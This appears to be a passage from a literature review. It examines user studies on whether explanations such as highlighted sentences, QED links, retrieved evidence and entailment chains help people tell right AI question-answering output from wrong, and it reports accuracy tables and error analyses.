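If an explanation makes people accept right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, they become more trusting but no better at telling the two apart. Their accuracy will still rise if the system is usually right. Researchers often avoid this problem by making half the answers wrong, so that the gain from accepting more right answers cancels the loss from accepting more wrong ones, and a person who accepts everything scores only 50%.

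Ratings of trust, helpfulness or preference can't replace a measure of how accurately people judge answers. People may like an explanation because it is short, fluent or close to what they would have written, even when the answer it supports is wrong.

### Adding links to a highlighted sentence

A limited search found only one study that tests both a fragment and a more structured explanation on this measure. Lamm and colleagues asked 354 people to judge answers to questions from Natural Questions. Everyone saw the question and a passage with the proposed answer highlighted, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also saw a rationale, the highlighted sentence containing the answer. For a third group, the researchers added the links of a QED explanation, using more highlights to match phrases in the question with phrases in the sentence that refer to the same thing.

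The researchers chose the 100 answers to be difficult. Half were right and half were wrong. The wrong ones were a real model's mistakes, and the right ones were answers to questions that the same model had failed to answer. Each rater judged about 40 answers. The table gives the percentage that each group judged correctly.

| Highlighting | Raters | Right answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
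| Answer only | 121 | 90.4 | about 45 | 67.5 |
| Answer and sentence | 117 | 92.4 | 47.1 | 69.7 |
| Answer, sentence and links | 116 | 90.6 | 49.7 | 70.2 |

(The first figure for wrong answers is calculated from the other two in its row.)

All three groups were poor at rejecting wrong answers. They accepted about 71% of the system's answers, even though the researchers had told them it was wrong about half the time.

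Compared with the sentence alone, the links helped raters catch another 2.6% of the wrong answers but led them to reject another 1.8% of the right ones. Overall accuracy was only half a percentage point higher. Raters may therefore have caught some of the additional wrong answers because they were more cautious in general. Lamm and colleagues note that raters became less willing to accept answers as explanations grew more complex.

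The statistical analysis allows for differences between raters and between questions. With the links, raters were significantly better at spotting wrong answers than with no explanation (*p* = 0.015). With the sentence alone, the improvement was not significant (*p* = 0.08). The analysis compares each display with no explanation, and the two estimated effects are close, so these results don't show that the links were better than the sentence. In this analysis, the links also made raters significantly worse at accepting right answers, although the raw percentages don't show this.

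Which display leads to more accurate judgments depends on how often the system is right. If the raters behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, the formula gives their accuracy as 87.9% with the sentence and 86.5% with the links. Accuracy would be equal for a system that was right about 59% of the time. These figures don't settle which display is preferable, because people might behave differently with a system they knew to be reliable, and accepting a wrong answer can do much more harm than rejecting a right one.

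The study probably understates how much chains could help, because every question could be answered from a single sentence, while the argument for chains is about questions that require several facts. The third group also saw linked phrases rather than written steps, so the display was closer to an annotated fragment than to an entailment tree.

In another respect, the study may be too generous, because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand to simulate a model that reasons in the QED format. When they trained a model to find the links, its F1 was only 64.6 out of 100, even though it was given the correct answer. Raters might have done worse with links with so many mistakes, or they might have learned to ignore them.

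### Evidence that the reader has not seen

Lamm and colleagues' raters could see the whole passage, so highlighting could direct their attention but couldn't give them new information. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested a system that searches Wikipedia and whose users see or hear only what it presents. They call the earlier gain from QED explanations marginal and point out that the QED study didn't compare the explanations with confidence scores.

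Their own study had seven conditions, with 75 online workers in each. Each worker judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by rejecting an answer. In every condition except the first, workers also saw the system's calibrated confidence, a percentage adjusted to match how often such answers are right.

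| What workers received | Medium | Answers judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Speech | 57.2 |
| Answer and confidence | Speech | 68.1 |
| The same, with a human-written summary | Speech | 71.3 |
| The same, with a passage | Speech | 70.4 |
| The same, with a sentence | Speech | 75.6 |
| The same, with a passage | Screen | 77.6 |
| The same, with a sentence | Screen | 74.7 |

A spoken sentence of evidence improved accuracy by 7.5 percentage points over confidence alone. Fragments also helped workers reject wrong answers. Workers accepted 40% of the wrong answers with confidence alone, 34% with a spoken sentence, 32% with a sentence on screen, and 30% with a passage on screen. González and colleagues suggest that explanations helped because the evidence was new to the workers. This would explain why a sentence made much more difference here than in the QED study.

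Two design choices make the fragments look somewhat better. No group saw the confidence score alone on screen, so the on-screen results can be compared only with a spoken baseline. The researchers also removed questions where the system answered correctly but its evidence didn't justify the answer, which real users would encounter.

Passages scored highest on screen, but their lead over sentences was not statistically significant. In speech, passages were significantly worse than sentences. They took 30 to 40 seconds to hear, compared with about 15 for a sentence, and a listener can't skip ahead or look back. Nearly 65% of workers found the spoken passages too long, while more than 85% found the same text the right length on screen.

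The summaries were as short as the single sentences and included more information from the passage, but workers did not do measurably better with them than with confidence alone. González and colleagues attribute this to the density of the information. A multi-step chain would probably be hard to follow by ear for the same reason, and the researchers considered even QED explanations too complex for speech.

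### How fragments misled people

González and colleagues also examined workers' mistakes. The most common cause, at 60% to 65% of errors in each explanation condition, was plausible evidence that did not answer the question. For example, the system answered "Saint Anthony of Padua" to a question about the patron saint of adoptive parents. Its evidence described Anthony as a Portuguese priest and Franciscan friar but didn't mention adoption or any patronage.

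Another 30% to 35% of errors involved words shared by the question and the evidence. When asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, the system answered 30 and quoted a sentence about the 30 teams in the National and American Leagues combined. Many workers accepted this answer even though the same sentence included the correct number, 15 teams in each league. Most of the remaining errors came from prior beliefs. For a question about where the longest bone in the body is, some workers accepted "femur", which names the bone but doesn't give its location.

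A more explicit explanation might have exposed some of these mistakes. In the QED format, the system would have to justify "30" by matching "National League" in the question to both leagues in the sentence. In a chain, it would have to justify "Saint Anthony" with a premise connecting him to adoptive parents, and a reader could see that the quoted text doesn't contain that premise. But a reader who knew nothing about saints might believe the premise if the system generated it. These mistakes suggest where chains could help, but González and colleagues didn't test whether they do.

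### Highlights, trust and accuracy

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, also studied readers who had the source text. They gave 136 people eight answers each, four right and four wrong, to questions about short passages. They told everyone that the answers and the explanations came from an AI system, although people had written some of them.

In one set of conditions, participants saw highlights made either by people or by one of two methods that estimate which words influenced a model. In the other set, they read written explanations. Some were extractions that copied or paraphrased the supporting text. Others came from ChatGPT, or from people who clarified the text or contrasted the answer with an alternative. Each set used different questions, so the two halves of the table aren't comparable.

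| Explanation | Answers judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| **Highlights** | |
| Integrated gradients (machine) | 80.8 |
| No highlights | 79.2 |
| Conservative LRP (machine) | 72.5 |
| Human highlights | 71.9 |
| Only the answer highlighted | 71.7 |
| **Explanations in words** | |
| Human explanations | 76.7 |
| No explanation | 72.5 |
| ChatGPT explanations | 67.5 |
| Text extractions | 67.5 |

None of the differences within either set is statistically significant. Each figure is based on about 120 judgments from 15 or 16 people, and Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to detect or rule out small effects. The study provides no evidence that highlights or explanations helped, but it can't show that they are useless.

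Participants' accuracy depended much more on whether the system was right than on the type of explanation. Across all conditions, they judged 95% of the right answers correctly but only 52% of the wrong ones, which is close to the pattern in the QED study. One question was about the title Genghis Khan received after his death. According to the passage, his son gave him the title "Khagan", but the system answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The highlights included the words "posthumously declared", which match the question well but refer to a different honour.

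Participants did not judge answers more accurately with the explanations they rated higher. They rated human highlights an average of 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than highlights from integrated gradients, although the integrated-gradients group had the highest accuracy. Participants also trusted text extractions significantly more than ChatGPT's explanations, but each group judged 81 of 120 answers correctly. People may have preferred the extractions for being shorter, or because they could find the same words in the passage.

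Participants who trusted the system more judged its answers less accurately. Judgment accuracy had a correlation of −0.38 with trust, −0.25 with satisfaction with the explanations and −0.26 with their perceived helpfulness. This is partly due to the study's design, because half the answers were wrong, which favors people who are suspicious of everything. With a more accurate system, the relationship could weaken or reverse. Pafla and colleagues' explanation is that people are more likely to accept a wrong answer when the argument for it is good, and that a poor argument can prompt them to check.

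González and colleagues likewise found that subjective ratings were unreliable. At least 80% of workers called confidence scores helpful, and about as many said the same of most kinds of explanation, but their accuracy in those conditions ranged from 68% to 78%. Half of the workers who received only the answer still said the response had helped them decide.

### Ratings of Entailer's chains

The best-known evidence that people like entailment chains comes from ratings. In *Entailer*, Tafjord and colleagues compared their system's chains with explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system that writes explanations as ordinary text. They took correct answers to 100 OBQA questions and showed six annotators from their own institute one explanation of each kind for each answer. The annotators did not know that the two explanations came from different systems.

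Annotators said the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in more than 70% of Entailer's chains and 34% of Macaw's explanations. They preferred Entailer's chain in 57% of comparisons and Macaw's explanation in 23%, and rated the two as similar in the rest. They judged about 90% of Entailer's premises correct and were unsure about almost all the others, which were mostly vague statements such as "Claws are used for cracking open shells".

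The ratings are good evidence that Entailer's chains give a clearer argument for a right answer than Macaw's text does. The chains had only one level of premises, so the ratings don't show how people would respond to a deeper tree. Both systems generated their explanations, and annotators might have preferred a sentence from a textbook to either one.

Every answer was right, so the ratings don't measure whether the chains help people spot errors. The features annotators valued could even be harmful when the answer is wrong. In the penny example, the conclusion clearly follows from the premises and both premises are relevant, so a reader who doesn't know that copper is non-magnetic could find the chain more convincing than the bare answer "yes".

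A quoted passage has an advantage over a chain like Entailer's because it can bring in information from outside the model. Entailer's premises come from the same network that chooses the answer, so a reader who lacks the relevant knowledge has no independent source to check them against. A chain built from retrieved facts would also provide outside information, but Tafjord and colleagues did not test one with users.

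### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

Some experimental evidence supports the concern that explanations make wrong answers more convincing. González and colleagues summarize a study by Bansal and colleagues on two tasks: classifying the sentiment of texts and answering questions from the LSAT, an admission test for American law schools. Explanations did not improve people's decisions compared with confidence scores, and they made people more likely to accept wrong predictions. According to Pafla and colleagues, experts wrote the LSAT explanations, so poor machine writing can't account for the result on that task.

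The LSAT questions require reasoning from a text that the reader can already see, so an explanation supplies an argument for the answer but adds little evidence that could count against a wrong one. This fits González and colleagues' suggestion that retrieved passages work because they provide new information.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compares arguments with evidence more directly, using answers from current language models. Explanations made people rely more on both right answers (*a* in the earlier formula) and wrong ones (*b*). Listing sources also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

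The explanations in that study were free text that argued for the answer, without marked premises or steps. The sources are not quite rationales, because users may have to open a link to find the relevant text, and they often don't. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on question answering in which participants opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. It suggests that the benefit of listing sources may come more from their apparent credibility than from their content.

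One of the 2025 findings favours showing the reasoning. People accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation contained inconsistencies than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. They could apparently use a visible flaw in the argument as a warning, which is the benefit supporters of chains expect. A consistent explanation built on a false premise would give no such warning.

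### Evidence and explanations together

A system can also show evidence alongside an explanation of how that evidence supports the answer. Warren and colleagues tested this with 208 people who each assessed eight factual claims. For every claim, an AI system predicted "true" or "false", gave its certainty as a percentage and offered two evidence documents that participants could open on the same screen. Participants chose between using the prediction and doing more research.

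One group also read an explanation of the verdict. For example, the system predicted "false" for the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The explanation was that the claim misrepresented a quotation, and that according to the original, a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. A second group read about which parts of the evidence made the system more or less certain. The third group read only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. The table gives percentages.

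| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions used | 76.1 | 71.4 | 72.8 |
| Wrong predictions used | 39.5 | 32.1 | 35.5 |
| Decisions based partly on the evidence | 71.0 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| Evidence documents opened for every claim | 57 | 55 | 83 |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the predictions. In all three groups, people used right predictions more often than wrong ones by a similar margin, 37 to 39 percentage points. Participants rated explanations in words as more helpful than the restated verdict, which is another case where ratings and decisions differed.

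Across the three groups, people said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanation in 51.8%. Only three participants never opened a document. In early trials, people had focused so much on the documents that they neglected the system's explanation, so the researchers changed the task to draw attention to it. They asked participants whether to use the system's prediction instead of whether the claim was true, and limited them to five minutes per claim. Participants still relied mainly on the evidence after these changes.

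The explanations may have saved some reading, since participants who had one were less likely to open every document. They could also help people check the system against the evidence. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanation more and the evidence less, but these correlations were fairly weak and don't show which came first.

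Every group had access to the evidence, so the study can't show how much the evidence improved decisions. It shows only that adding an explanation made no detectable difference. Choosing "more research" when the prediction was right is also not clearly a mistake, because a careful fact-checker might want another source anyway.

Evidence can also mislead people. Warren and colleagues left out the names of sources to avoid bias and told participants that all the documents were reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to guess who had written the documents, and took statistics as a sign of credibility. A fragment with precise numbers could therefore persuade people even if it came from a poor source.

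### Showing a language model's own steps

None of these studies used chains of thought as explanations. In the trial by Lim and colleagues, described earlier, people saw a model's written steps and located planted errors most often when the steps were a plain chain of thought. But no group received a supporting fragment instead, and participants were told to look for errors. Ordinary users don't get that instruction and might accept a fluent chain without checking it. The trial of TeachMe with real users measured how well their corrections taught the system, not how well they judged its answers.

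*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment on whether people notice flaws in a chain of thought when judging what a model says. Each participant sees an image with a scenario, a moral judgment and the model's reasoning for it. The researchers alter some chains by leaving something out, introducing an inconsistency or adding an invented detail. Separately, they change how confident the wording sounds. This can separate trust based on the quality of the reasoning from trust based on its tone, which would be mixed together in a comparison of ordinary explanations.

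Moral judgments about images differ greatly from science questions, and many have no agreed right answer, so researchers can't always score whether people were right to accept an answer. The same alterations would be easier to interpret with multi-hop questions, where researchers know both the correct answer and the facts that support it. They could give one group the supporting sentences, another the chain and a third both, then count how many right and wrong answers each group accepts.
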